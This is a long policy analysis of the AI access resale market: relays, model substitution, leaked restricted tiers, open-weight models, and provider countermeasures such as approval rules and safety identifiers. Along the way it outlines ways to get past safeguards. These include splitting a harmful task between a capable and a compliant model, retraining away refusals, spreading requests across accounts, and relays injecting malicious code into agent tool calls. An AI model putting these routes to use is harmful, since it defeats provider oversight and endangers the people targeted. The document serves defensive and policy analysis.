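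Relays also change, so passing one test doesn't show that a relay will stay reliable. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six relays for a second time, cleared three and flagged two for the first time. One of those two charged the official price and had matched the official GPT-6 Astra almost exactly in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes said the prize had not yet been awarded, so part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

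Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms for suspected model substitution, mostly endpoints selling expensive models. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports far less substitution, with signs of it at 10 of 171 endpoints and persistent signs at only 2 of 149. BazaarLink has a commercial interest in this market, so it may benefit from making resale look trustworthy. Its method could also explain some of the difference, because it made only 625 test runs, fewer than four per endpoint, and counted a signal as persistent only if it recurred.

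None of these audits used a random sample of relays. Wu and colleagues, for example, left out those that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, and so probably missed much of the Chinese market. The audits can also miss substitution at the relays they test. When Wu and colleagues simulated replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected it only 4% of the time. Conversely, a flagged relay may be using the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues found that changes in configuration alone could make an unaltered model fail their test. The audits show that substitution is a real risk, but not what share of relay customers it affects.

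### Official routes vary too

An audit compares a relay with the official model, but the official model can also change. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed the public documentation of seven companies that develop models and six that host them. None published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation to the system now serving customers. The paper also reports small tests in which behaviour varied between hosts of the same DeepSeek model, between languages and over 30 days.

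The differences can be large even when nobody is reselling access illicitly. In June 2026, a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's own API and through a legitimate aggregator, with instructions to be as helpful as possible. A panel of AI graders judged 57% of the aggregator's answers harmful and 12% of Google's. On a simpler measure, the aggregator's rate fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, while the version label stayed the same. The test covered one model and a small set of requests, so it doesn't show that such gaps are common. But users can't infer from a model's name alone which safeguards they will face, with or without a relay.

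### Dangers to the buyer

A person who uses a relay to escape a provider's safeguards also gives up some protection of their own. Most obviously, they can get worse answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' exam questions, a woman in active labour with major bleeding asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official Gemini-2.5-flash chose the correct answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. Through all three relays, the model chose the wrong answer every time. A doctor or student using a relay would have had no warning that the model was less reliable than the official one.

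Customers may also pay for text they never sent. Wu and colleagues found that identical requests had between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens at five relays than on the official API. They could check the bill at only one of the five, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

The risks are greater for people who use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent issues tool calls, such as an instruction to install a program, and the customer's computer runs them. A relay can alter a tool call after it has passed the provider's filter, so the provider cannot catch the change.

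Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid services bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code. The researchers also planted decoy passwords and keys in their traffic. Seventeen services touched decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. At the 2% rate found among free services, someone who tried ten would have about an 18% chance that at least one would insert malicious code (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

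A quick trial may not reveal a dangerous service. One service changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, and another targeted only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. Their requests were short and separate, and they tested services that take credit cards or PayPal, which may be more reputable. Even so, four of the relays they tested returned tool calls that the request had expressly forbidden.

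An honest relay can expose its customers too, if it buys access from someone careless or dishonest. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy relays, and other people found them and sent about two billion tokens through them. This traffic exposed 99 passwords or keys and included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A customer chooses only the first relay in a chain and usually can't see the rest, so some of the people whose traffic reached the decoys may have been paying a relay they had good reason to trust.

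Customers can partly protect themselves by having their own software block risky commands. Software that screened for unusual tool calls caught 89% of simple insertions but only about half of the evasive ones, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study. Providers could offer more thorough protection by signing each answer cryptographically, so that the customer's software could detect any change made on the way. If the signature also covered the model's name, it would expose most model substitution. Liu and colleagues found no provider that offers such a check. Providers may have mixed feelings about it, because it would make relays safer for the customers they are trying to exclude.

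## Is less-filtered access itself resold, and do downloadable models matter more?

Relay customers mostly pay for a lower price or for a model they can't buy where they live. Much of the criminal trade works the same way. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who hijack accounts and exploit free trial credits to resell access at a profit. But resale can spread the weakest safeguards only if someone also sells answers that buyers couldn't get from their own accounts. A few cases come close to this, and one of them reached a court.

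### The network Microsoft sued

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate content that its rules prohibit. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four people, whom the company placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

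According to the complaint, the network stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published the same day, attributes the thefts to credentials that customers had left exposed in public places. It divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who supplied them to others, and users who made the images. The providers often offered several tiers of service at different prices.

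The complaint calls this "hacking-as-a-service" and says it produced thousands of harmful images. Many were intimate images of celebrities, made without their consent.

Less-filtered access was clearly part of what the network sold. Microsoft alleges that the tools helped users get past its filters, and that the sellers supplied instructions for making illicit content. In Microsoft's account, the network took access that belonged to other people and used its own software to defeat the safeguards. The permissiveness didn't come from Azure's lenient tier, which gives full control over filtering to trusted customers whom Microsoft has approved. The scheme combined theft with a jailbreak rather than exploiting a difference between two sets of terms, so giving every Azure customer the same filter would not have prevented it.

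Theft also weakened the account-level safeguards. When Microsoft confirms abuse on an account, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends access. If the key is stolen, that email goes to the victim, who can cancel the key, but the thief keeps any other stolen keys.

Some of the network's users may not have cared about the filters. Three of the seven users described in the complaint did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and they may have just wanted free or cheap image generation. But the seven users Microsoft traced are too few to represent the whole customer base. The network's size is also uncertain. A message to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but some of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame one another.

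Under a court order, Microsoft seized a website that the network depended on, and in February 2025 the company was preparing criminal referrals. By July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* listed no arrest or conviction in this case, though it mentioned arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two others. The seizure probably made the business harder to run, but there is no public sign that anyone has gone to prison for it.

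### Leaks from restricted tiers

The best-documented leak of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general sale. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic limited the release to 40 major technology firms to give them a head start in fixing security flaws. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release. Bloomberg based the original story on a person familiar with the matter, whose account was supported by screenshots and a live demonstration.

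Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but did not confirm the other details at the time.

Nobody reported that the group had sold its access. It also didn't seem to be looking for looser filters, since it had reportedly avoided using Mythos for cybersecurity work. The members may simply have wanted to try a model that other people couldn't have. Still, the case shows how hard it is to keep even a small tier closed. Forty firms have many employees and contractors. If 2,000 people had access to the model, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

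Criminal forums provide evidence that people sell vetted access for its permissiveness. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a user who argued that vetted access to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 was the only stable option. The user thought Fable 5 was smarter but useless for their purposes if they couldn't get past its restrictions. Several others asked how to get a vetted account, and one claimed to have paid $500 for one. A seller then advertised such accounts for $140 and later raised the price to $600, citing high demand.

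ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims. The seller may have had no vetted accounts, and an asking price doesn't prove that anyone paid it. But the same seller offered ordinary API keys at 80% off the official price, while vetted accounts supposedly sold for hundreds of dollars. Unless those accounts came with a lot of prepaid usage, any buyers were paying for fewer restrictions.

At these prices, vetted access would be worth buying only for people with a fairly valuable aim. In the earlier route-choice example, the permissive tier delivered 70% of the aim's value after blocking, and the open-weight model delivered 40% at a cost of $10. If the permissive tier costs $140 in total, it becomes the better choice once the aim is worth about $433 (130 ÷ 0.3). At $600, the threshold rises to about $1,967. If the buyer also has an even chance of being cheated, and would then fall back on the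 open-weight model, the threshold rises to nearly $4,000 (595 ÷ 0.15).

Sharing could lower the threshold again. If ten people split a genuine $600 account, each would pay $60 and each person's threshold would fall to $167. Resale is therefore most dangerous when one vetted account can serve many strangers, which is also when the provider has the most unusual activity to notice.

Even a genuine vetted account still has some safeguards. OpenAI refuses approved defenders less often, but it still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. A buyer who wants help with clearly criminal work may pay $600 and still get a refusal.

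Other sellers offer permissive chatbots without mentioning a provider's tiers. Rapid7, another security company, describes criminal chatbots promoted for "uncensored output". Independent evidence of what these tools can do is limited. ReliaQuest found a copycat of one defunct tool on sale for $15 or $50 a month, far less than the vetted accounts cost. Such a tool could run on a jailbroken hosted model or a free open-weight one, and the customer may have no way of knowing which.

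### Why are there so few cases?

Vetted groups are small, and reselling access is risky for their members. A security tester who rents out an approved account risks losing both the account and the trust of clients. Selling is also riskier than quiet sharing because a seller has to advertise, accept payment and deal with strangers, any of whom could be an investigator. The Mythos group did none of this, which may be why it could keep using the model for about two weeks before the story broke. Small numbers and close supervision therefore explain the lack of resale better than they would explain a lack of leaks.

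Low demand is another possibility. The forum posts show that some criminals want vetted accounts, but many may not need them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that also described the dating apps, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except one illicit distillation case, which involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. One case was a suspected Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Such operators evidently got a lot of help from models on general sale.

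However, approved customers can get adjusted filters on Opus too, so we can't tell from a list of model names whether any of the accounts were vetted. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it could choose only from cases it had detected.

Some cases are probably not publicly known. The Mythos leak became public because someone described it to a journalist. A reseller with a working vetted account has reason to keep quiet outside the forums where it finds customers, and a provider that catches one can close the account without announcing it. Stolen keys can also stay in use for some time. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

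So the small number of known cases doesn't show that leaks are rare, but it does suggest that vetted access has not become a mass market like the one for cheap tokens. Relays advertise openly to students and programmers, and a similar trade in vetted accounts would need many buyers, which would make it hard to hide. Criminals can also get some of the same freedom from models that have no vetted tier, which limits what they will pay for vetted access.

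### Downloadable models and the lowest safeguard

Open-weight models already provide a route with almost no safeguards, whatever happens to vetted accounts. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download it can retrain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that retraining on a few dozen examples could remove the refusals within minutes.

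If only the lowest block rate on any route mattered, the effective safeguard level would already be close to zero, and a leaked vetted account could hardly lower it. But the account can give users access to a more capable model.

How much resold less-filtered access adds depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, which DeepSeek claimed could rival the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. But ReliaQuest says that Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which criminals discuss on the forums, still can't match the peak performance of the best hosted models.

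The gap also differs between tasks. An open-weight model might be as good as a hosted one at writing a scam email but much worse at carrying out a long attack on a well-defended network. A restricted preview may be more capable than anything on general sale, so a leak could give an attacker a longer lead than a vetted account for an ordinary model would.

Here is a made-up example of what the gap means for a person planning an attack:

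| Route | Tasks the model can do | Requests blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model, ordinary tier | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Same model, leaked vetted account | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Open-weight model | 35% | 0% | 35% |

The leaked account raises the share of tasks the attacker can complete by 13 percentage points, from the 35% already possible with the open-weight model to 48%. Comparing the leaked account only with the ordinary tier, which completes 6%, would overstate the gain as 42 points. If an open-weight model that can do 50% of the tasks comes out a few months later, the leaked account adds nothing, even though its filter still blocks only 20% of requests.

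The safeguard floor depends on the task and the date. Open-weight models set it for any task they can already do well enough. A permissive hosted tier can set it for harder tasks until an open-weight model catches up. A new generation of hosted models opens another gap, so hosted models may always keep some lead.

Many criminals seem content with weaker models. ReliaQuest found forum users moving towards open-weight models, despite their lower performance, because the models are predictable, can run privately and don't depend on a provider keeping an account open. Their reasons include account bans as well as filters, which suggests that account-level safeguards drive some people away from hosted models.

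Yet not everyone who could use an open-weight model chooses to. Downloadable image generators already existed in 2024, when Storm-2139's customers were making images with DALL·E. According to the complaint, the network designed its tools so that less skilled people could use stolen keys without writing code. Those customers may have paid for convenience, or for better pictures. The most capable open-weight models also need far more computing power than a home computer has.

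### Which harms depend on the gap?

Hosted models' lead of a few months over open-weight models matters little for harms that older models can already support. If last year's open-weight model can write convincing fake bank messages, keeping fraudsters away from this year's best hosted model won't stop them from producing them. Restricting access could still limit how much of a complicated fraud they can automate.

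The lead can matter a great deal when defenders use it to remove the danger. For example, if a new hosted model could find 100 unknown flaws in widely used software, defenders with early access might fix 80 of them in six months. An attacker who had to wait for an equally good open-weight model would by then find only the remaining 20, but one with a leaked account on the first day could have looked for all 100. A leak soon after release can therefore do much more damage than the same leak half a year later, which made the timing of the Mythos leak worrying even though the group reportedly attacked nobody.

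That reasoning assumes people install the fixes in time. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gets little from a six-month head start, since the flaw is still there when the open-weight model arrives. Publishing a fix can even help attackers find the flaw.

For biological weapons, a six-month delay gives governments only a short time to improve vaccines, surveillance and controls on laboratory supplies. Once an open-weight model can give useful help, people can keep copies of it indefinitely, whereas a provider can end a leak of equally capable access by closing the account and withdrawing the model. For this kind of harm, a developer's decision to publish a model's parameters may therefore matter much more than a single leaked account, unless one answer from that account is enough to enable the harm.

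### Using two models together

A person can also combine routes, which the comparison so far has not considered. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt studied tasks that a capable model refused and a weaker, more compliant model couldn't do well. They split each task so that the capable model handled difficult parts that looked harmless and the weaker model handled the rest. In some experiments a person chose the split, and in others the weaker model did.

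The combination often succeeded where each model failed alone. In writing code with security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight model Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded 3% by itself. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those figures. The capable model never has to give a harmful answer, so its refusals can work as intended and still fail to prevent the harm.

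A simple example shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose a project has eight hard steps that look innocent and two easy steps that are plainly harmful. An open-weight model completes each hard step 60% of the time and each easy step 95% of the time, so it finishes the whole project only 1.5% of the time (0.6⁸ × 0.95²). A strict hosted model completes each hard step 95% of the time but always refuses the easy ones. If the hosted model does the hard steps and the open-weight model does the easy ones, they finish the project 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

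The benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the open-weight model's chance on each hard step rises to 90%, it can finish the project by itself 39% of the time. Adding the hosted model then raises the chance by about half, compared with fortyfold before. Not every project can be split this way. Sometimes the hardest step also reveals the purpose, and a novice may not know which questions to ask.

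In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected tasks that leading models consistently refused and that were too difficult for weaker open-weight models. Splitting the tasks into harmless-looking requests was still an effective way to get help. They recommended defences that examine a user's requests together instead of one at a time. A relay weakens this account-level safeguard when it spreads a customer's requests over many accounts. It can therefore contribute to this kind of harm even if it leaves the standard filter in place.

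A provider could respond by filtering the innocent parts too. But if each hard step is also something a student or engineer might ask for, blocking it would mostly affect those users.

### Do strict filters push people to open-weight models?

A user who runs into a strict filter can switch to a model that nobody monitors. Gomes makes a general version of this argument, mainly against restrictions on open-weight models. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where less oversight is possible. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

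The survey shows that people work around bans, but employees who use a forbidden chatbot to write reports are not much like people planning attacks. The forum posts are more relevant. ReliaQuest describes criminals who used to discuss how to get past a model's refusals and now ask which model has the fewest constraints.

ReliaQuest nevertheless concludes that guardrails are worth having, because they can push criminals onto weaker or less reliable models. The disagreement is partly about what a provider loses when criminals leave, since the provider of a hosted model may spot an attack and warn somebody. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it reported, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Nobody can do that for a model running on the attacker's own computer.

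Suppose 100 people with harmful aims use a hosted model with a loose filter. Monitoring catches 20 of them in time, and 70% of the other 80 succeed, so there are 56 successful attacks. If the provider tightens the filter and all 100 move to an open-weight model with a 40% success rate, 40 attacks succeed. The stricter filter has helped, although the provider can no longer see any of these people. If 60% succeed with the open-weight model, there are 60 successful attacks, slightly more than with the loose filter.

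The argument that strictness backfires therefore becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up. But it assumes everyone switches to them. If 30 of the 100 give up because they can't run an open-weight model or don't want to bother, even a 60% success rate among the rest means only 42 successful attacks. The people who give up are probably the least skilled, so the benefit of strictness may be larger for common fraud than for attacks that only experts would attempt.

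Honest users can also leave a provider, as Hugging Face did when American models refused to help it investigate a hack. Vetted access is one form of the supervised alternative that Gomes asks for, since it gives defenders a reason to stay with a provider that can monitor what they do. If a provider closed its vetted tier to prevent leaks, some defenders would switch to open-weight models, which attackers could still use too.

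## What do limits on resale change?

A provider can keep its better tiers open and limit resale by making resold access more expensive, less reliable or harder to find. In the route-choice model, these limits raise the price p or the personal access cost c, or reduce q, the share of a person's aim that the route can deliver. Who leaves the resale route depends on which of these changes.

Suppose enforcement pushes a relay's price from 14 cents to 40 cents per dollar of official usage. A programmer who uses $500 worth of Claude a month now pays $200 instead of $70, and may well switch to another model. Someone who needs $2 worth of answers to plan an attack pays 80 cents instead of 28 and will hardly notice. A higher price per request mostly affects people who send a lot of requests, including spammers and companies copying models as well as programmers. If finding a working relay instead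 takes two evenings, the programmer gets months of use for that effort, while someone who wants a single answer gets only that answer. That may put off an opportunist, though probably not someone with a lot to gain.

### Contracts and closed accounts

OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, or to set up the service in a way that avoids its usage limits. Anthropic also bans unauthorised resale. These clauses by themselves do little to deter a relay that opens accounts under false names, because it has no good standing to lose. They should matter more to a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but the record there is mixed. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from mid-2026, says that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude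 accounts through its Singapore entity and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Anthropic's terms prohibited both. Other companies may have obeyed the ban, but news reports wouldn't cover their compliance.

The clauses give a provider grounds to close accounts. A closure hurts a relay more if the account was expensive or had produced little usage. If a $200 subscription yields $2,000 of usage in a month, the relay pays 10 cents per dollar of usage. If the provider closes such accounts after ten days on average and keeps the fee, each yields about $667 of usage and the relay's cost rises to 30 cents per dollar, which it can't sustain if it sells at 14 cents.

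If an account opened with a stolen card costs the relay $10 and yields $500 of usage, the relay pays 2 cents per dollar of usage. Closing the account three times as fast raises that to 6 cents, and the relay still makes a profit. Faster closures therefore do the most damage to relays that pay for their subscriptions, and can leave more of the market to those that steal. To avoid this, a provider has to catch stolen cards and keys especially quickly, or stop the accounts from being opened.

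A relay that loses its accounts can often replace them quickly, as in the Alibaba case, so closures mainly add to its costs. The resale price is a rough measure of how much, since relays should have to charge more if accounts become more expensive to replace. In 2026 relays were still selling access at discounts of 86% or more, so closures had not made it expensive, although it might have been even cheaper without them. A relay can also absorb higher costs by substituting a weaker model at the same advertised price, so anyone using price as a measure would also need to test the answers.

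### Sharing what each provider knows

Many relays sell several companies' models, so a relay that Anthropic has identified may also hold accounts with OpenAI and Google. If the companies shared the internet addresses that relays use, each could act on the others' discoveries. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 40% chance of identifying a given relay in a month. Sharing would raise each company's chance of learning about the relay that month from 40% to 78%, the chance that at least one of the three identifies it (1 − 0.6³).

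Providers that share a list of relays would also share their mistakes. If each of three providers has an independent 1% chance of wrongly listing a university's network as a relay, the university has about a 3% chance of ending up on the common list. Its students could then lose access to all three companies' models because of one company's error. A shared list would need a way to correct entries and drop old ones, since a relay's address may belong to a hotel three months later.

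Addresses are also less informative to a provider than they seem. The relays in Team Cymru's scan were spread over hundreds of networks, and a relay may contact the provider from a different address than the one where it receives customers' requests. Sharing addresses would probably be most useful against large relays with stable equipment, whose operators would lose the most by moving.

### Narrowing the price gap

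A provider can also make it less profitable to share out subscriptions. If F is the fee and U is the most usage a plan allows, valued at metered prices, a relay pays at least F/U for each dollar of usage it resells. With a transaction cost of t per dollar, it can undercut the metered price only if

F/U + t < 1.

The provider controls F, U and the metered price, so it can shrink the resale margin without knowing which subscribers are relays. The new terms apply to everyone, so a relay can't avoid them by using false names or replacement accounts.

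Honest subscribers pay for this. Imagine 100 subscribers to a $200 plan that allows $2,000 of usage. Eighty of them use $300 worth a month, fifteen are heavy users who need $1,000 worth, and five are relays that use all $2,000. The provider wants to raise the relays' cost from 10 cents per dollar of usage to 40 cents, and has three ways to do it:

| Change | 80 ordinary subscribers | 15 heavy users | Main cost falls on |
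|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit to $500 of usage | Still pay $200 | Pay $700: the fee plus $500 of metered usage | Heavy users |
| Raise the fee to $800 | Pay $300 by switching to metered access | Pay $800 | All honest subscribers |
| Cut metered prices by 75% | Pay $75 by switching to metered access | Pay $200 to subscribe, or $250 if metered | The provider |

The lower limit does the least harm overall, but fifteen people still pay $500 more each because of five relays. They also lose some of the comfort of a flat fee, because they have to think more about the price of each request. The 75% price cut benefits customers, but a business that paid $10,000 a month for metered access would now pay $2,500, which might not cover the provider's cost of running the model.

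Providers sometimes widen the gap for their own commercial reasons. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that subscribers' usage allowances were reset several times in 2026. Resets help programmers who have run out, but they also give resellers more usage to sell for the same fee. The commentary puts the price of access from pooled accounts at 5% to 30% of the official price. If subscriptions cost relays 40 cents per dollar of usage, relays could no longer use them to sell in that range without a loss, and would have to rely on theft, free credits or substitution.

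If the price gap narrowed, customers who came for the discount would leave. People barred from buying by a regional restriction might stay, because they can't get the official price. A relay could buy metered access at $1 and sell it to them for $1.20. The remaining market would be smaller and consist of people who want access badly enough to pay a markup.

This smaller market could be easier to police. Suppose five of a relay's 1,000 customers are planning attacks. If higher prices drive away 900 of the others, those five go from 0.5% of customers to 5%, and there is much less ordinary traffic to hide their requests. The same would be true for a company copying a model.

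### What could the authorities do?

In a November 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argue that the resellers supplying China are acting illegally and that the US government already has the tools to act against them. If they are right, it could do so without a new law from Congress on AI resale.

The argument is strongest for relays that use stolen cards or keys, because paying with someone else's card is fraud whatever the thief buys. It is weaker for some other ways around a regional restriction. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies' use of foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and reimbursed subscriptions broke Anthropic's terms but neither US nor Chinese law, according to Free Press Journal. This doesn't directly contradict Feldman, since an engineer whose employer reimburses a subscription isn't running a resale business.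 But it does mean that prosecutors can't necessarily act on a breach of a provider's rules. A relay that pays for its subscriptions and shares them out falls between these cases, and its legal position may depend on what it told the provider when it opened the accounts.

Legal risk reduces a reseller's expected profit, as any other transaction cost does. A reseller who makes $50,000 a year and faces a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000, and would probably carry on. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100,000 and the business isn't worth running. Most sellers in China face far less than a 1% chance of such a loss in American courts. The hosting companies, card issuers and account suppliers they depend on may be easier to reach, as the website that Microsoft seized from Storm-2139 was.

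Here too, closing individual relays achieves less when they are replaced quickly. Suppose there are 10,000 relays, the authorities shut down 1,000 every month, and each takes three days to reopen or be replaced. On an average day, 1% of the relays are offline (1,000 closures × 3 days, out of 10,000 relays × 30 days). If replacement took 30 days instead, perhaps because the authorities had cut off a major source of payment cards, the same number of closures would keep 10% offline. The same effort therefore achieves far more when it targets something that many relays share and can't easily replace than when it closes relays one by one.

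### OpenAI's approval rule

All these measures are meant to make unapproved resale less attractive. OpenAI has also set conditions for intermediaries that want to operate openly. It announced them on 21 October 2026 in a post that its *Safety* page lists as "Broad access through consistent standards", and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 20 November. These conditions cover who may pass access on, while Anthropic's latest regional rule, which took effect eight days earlier, covers who may use Claude.

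Under OpenAI's usage policies, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly, must first get the company's review and approval. This includes a service that sells customers a key for sending GPT-6 any request they like. An app that only uses a model to power its own features, such as a travel app that uses GPT-6 to suggest itineraries, doesn't need approval but still has to follow the rest of the policy. The policy doesn't define direct access precisely enough to settle whether a general-purpose chat app that passes on nearly everything its users type needs approval.

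The limits on resale partly restore OpenAI's older system of reviewing applications built on its models, but only intermediaries now need prior approval. In October 2022, according to the policy's changelog, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an app. In November it replaced registration with monitoring for violations.

OpenAI's announcement, not the policy itself, sets out what an approved intermediary must do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), these duties apply to services such as AI gateways and model routers, which choose a model for each request. Approved services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement. *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, lists the same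 three duties.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI reasons that a model's built-in safeguards remain in place when an intermediary resells access, while the protections around the model need the intermediary's cooperation. Gemini's answers through an aggregator differed from those through Google's own API, which suggests that matching those protections could make a real difference even among legitimate companies.

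Coordinated enforcement, as Huxiu explains it, means that a user banned from one service shouldn't be able to continue on another. For example, if ten approved gateways each closed an account after three harmful requests, a person could make 30 attempts by moving from one gateway to the next. If the filters stopped 90% of independent attempts, that person would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). If a ban on one gateway applied to all ten, the person would get only three attempts, and the chance would be 27%. Without shared bans, ten gateways can therefore offer much less protection than one, even if their filters are identical.

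### Blocking one customer instead of the whole service

When thousands of people share an intermediary's access, OpenAI may see only one caller. According to its developer guide, OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

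Safety identifiers allow a narrower response. The intermediary attaches a code to each request, and each end user's code stays the same from one request to the next. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the user's email address or internal user number, which means converting it with a calculation that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person without receiving that person's name.

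Suppose a gateway has 10,000 customers and three of them keep asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the gateway doesn't send an identifier for each customer with its requests, it gets a warning and has about a week to find the three before all its customers lose access. If it does send identifiers, OpenAI can act against the three directly. OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and later requests with that identifier return an error. The gateway can also have notices of warnings and blocks sent directly to its own investigators.

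Identifiers also restore some of the monitoring over time that is lost when requests pass through a relay, because all the requests in a split-up project carry the same code. The guide currently mentions restrictions on identifiers only for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, but linking requests by identifier could in principle also expose a fraud campaign.

The guide recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. An honest gateway still has a reason to use them, since they reduce the risk that a few customers will cause it to lose the rest. A relay that hides from OpenAI has no such reason, because accurate identifiers would show that what looked like one customer was hundreds of people.

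Even on an approved service, a code identifies a person only as reliably as the intermediary's own accounts do. OpenAI tells developers to make sure that blocked users can't simply open new accounts. A block also may not apply when the person moves to another service. If two gateways make their codes from their own internal user numbers, the same customer will have a different code on each, so coordinated enforcement needs another way to recognise people.

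Mistakes are more serious than they would be with ordinary bans, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier. Suppose a million people use approved gateways and 20 of them are planning something dangerous. A system that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users will also block about 100 innocent people, who make up 85% of everyone blocked (100 ÷ 118). OpenAI's requirement of high confidence may keep the real error rate well below one in 10,000. But a biologist who is blocked by mistake would have to persuade the gateway to issue a new identifier, and the gateway is supposed to refuse that request when it comes from a real attacker.

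Huxiu slightly overstates the conflict between the rule and anonymous services when it calls them incompatible. Its example is a large relay whose customers log in with a blockchain account and pay without giving their names. A safety identifier needs to be stable, and a blockchain account can be stable without revealing its owner. But a blocked customer can open another account at almost no cost, so the block would last only until they did.

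### Better approved routes and the routes that remain

By early December 2026 OpenAI's rule was about two weeks old, so it is better judged by its design than by its results. It is designed to raise the safeguards on approved routes. It has little direct effect on relays that were already breaking OpenAI's rules, though it makes cases against them simpler, because OpenAI now has to show only that an intermediary operated without approval, not that it handled misuse badly.

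Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful requests, 600 go through legitimate gateways that stop 70% of them, and 400 go through relays that stop 50%. Then 380 get through (180 + 200). If the rule raises the gateways' rate to 90%, the total falls to 260 (60 + 200). If the senders of 100 gateway requests respond by switching to relays, 300 get through (50 + 250). The benefit disappears only if 300 of the 600 gateway requests move.

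The most permissive route stops 50% of requests throughout. The rule helps because some people with harmful aims don't know about relays, don't trust them or have no easy way to pay them. If all of them could use relays as easily as gateways, they would have done so from the start, and the rule would achieve nothing. Making relays harder to use would keep more of these people on the approved routes, so the two kinds of limit work better together than alone.

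### Safety or commercial control?

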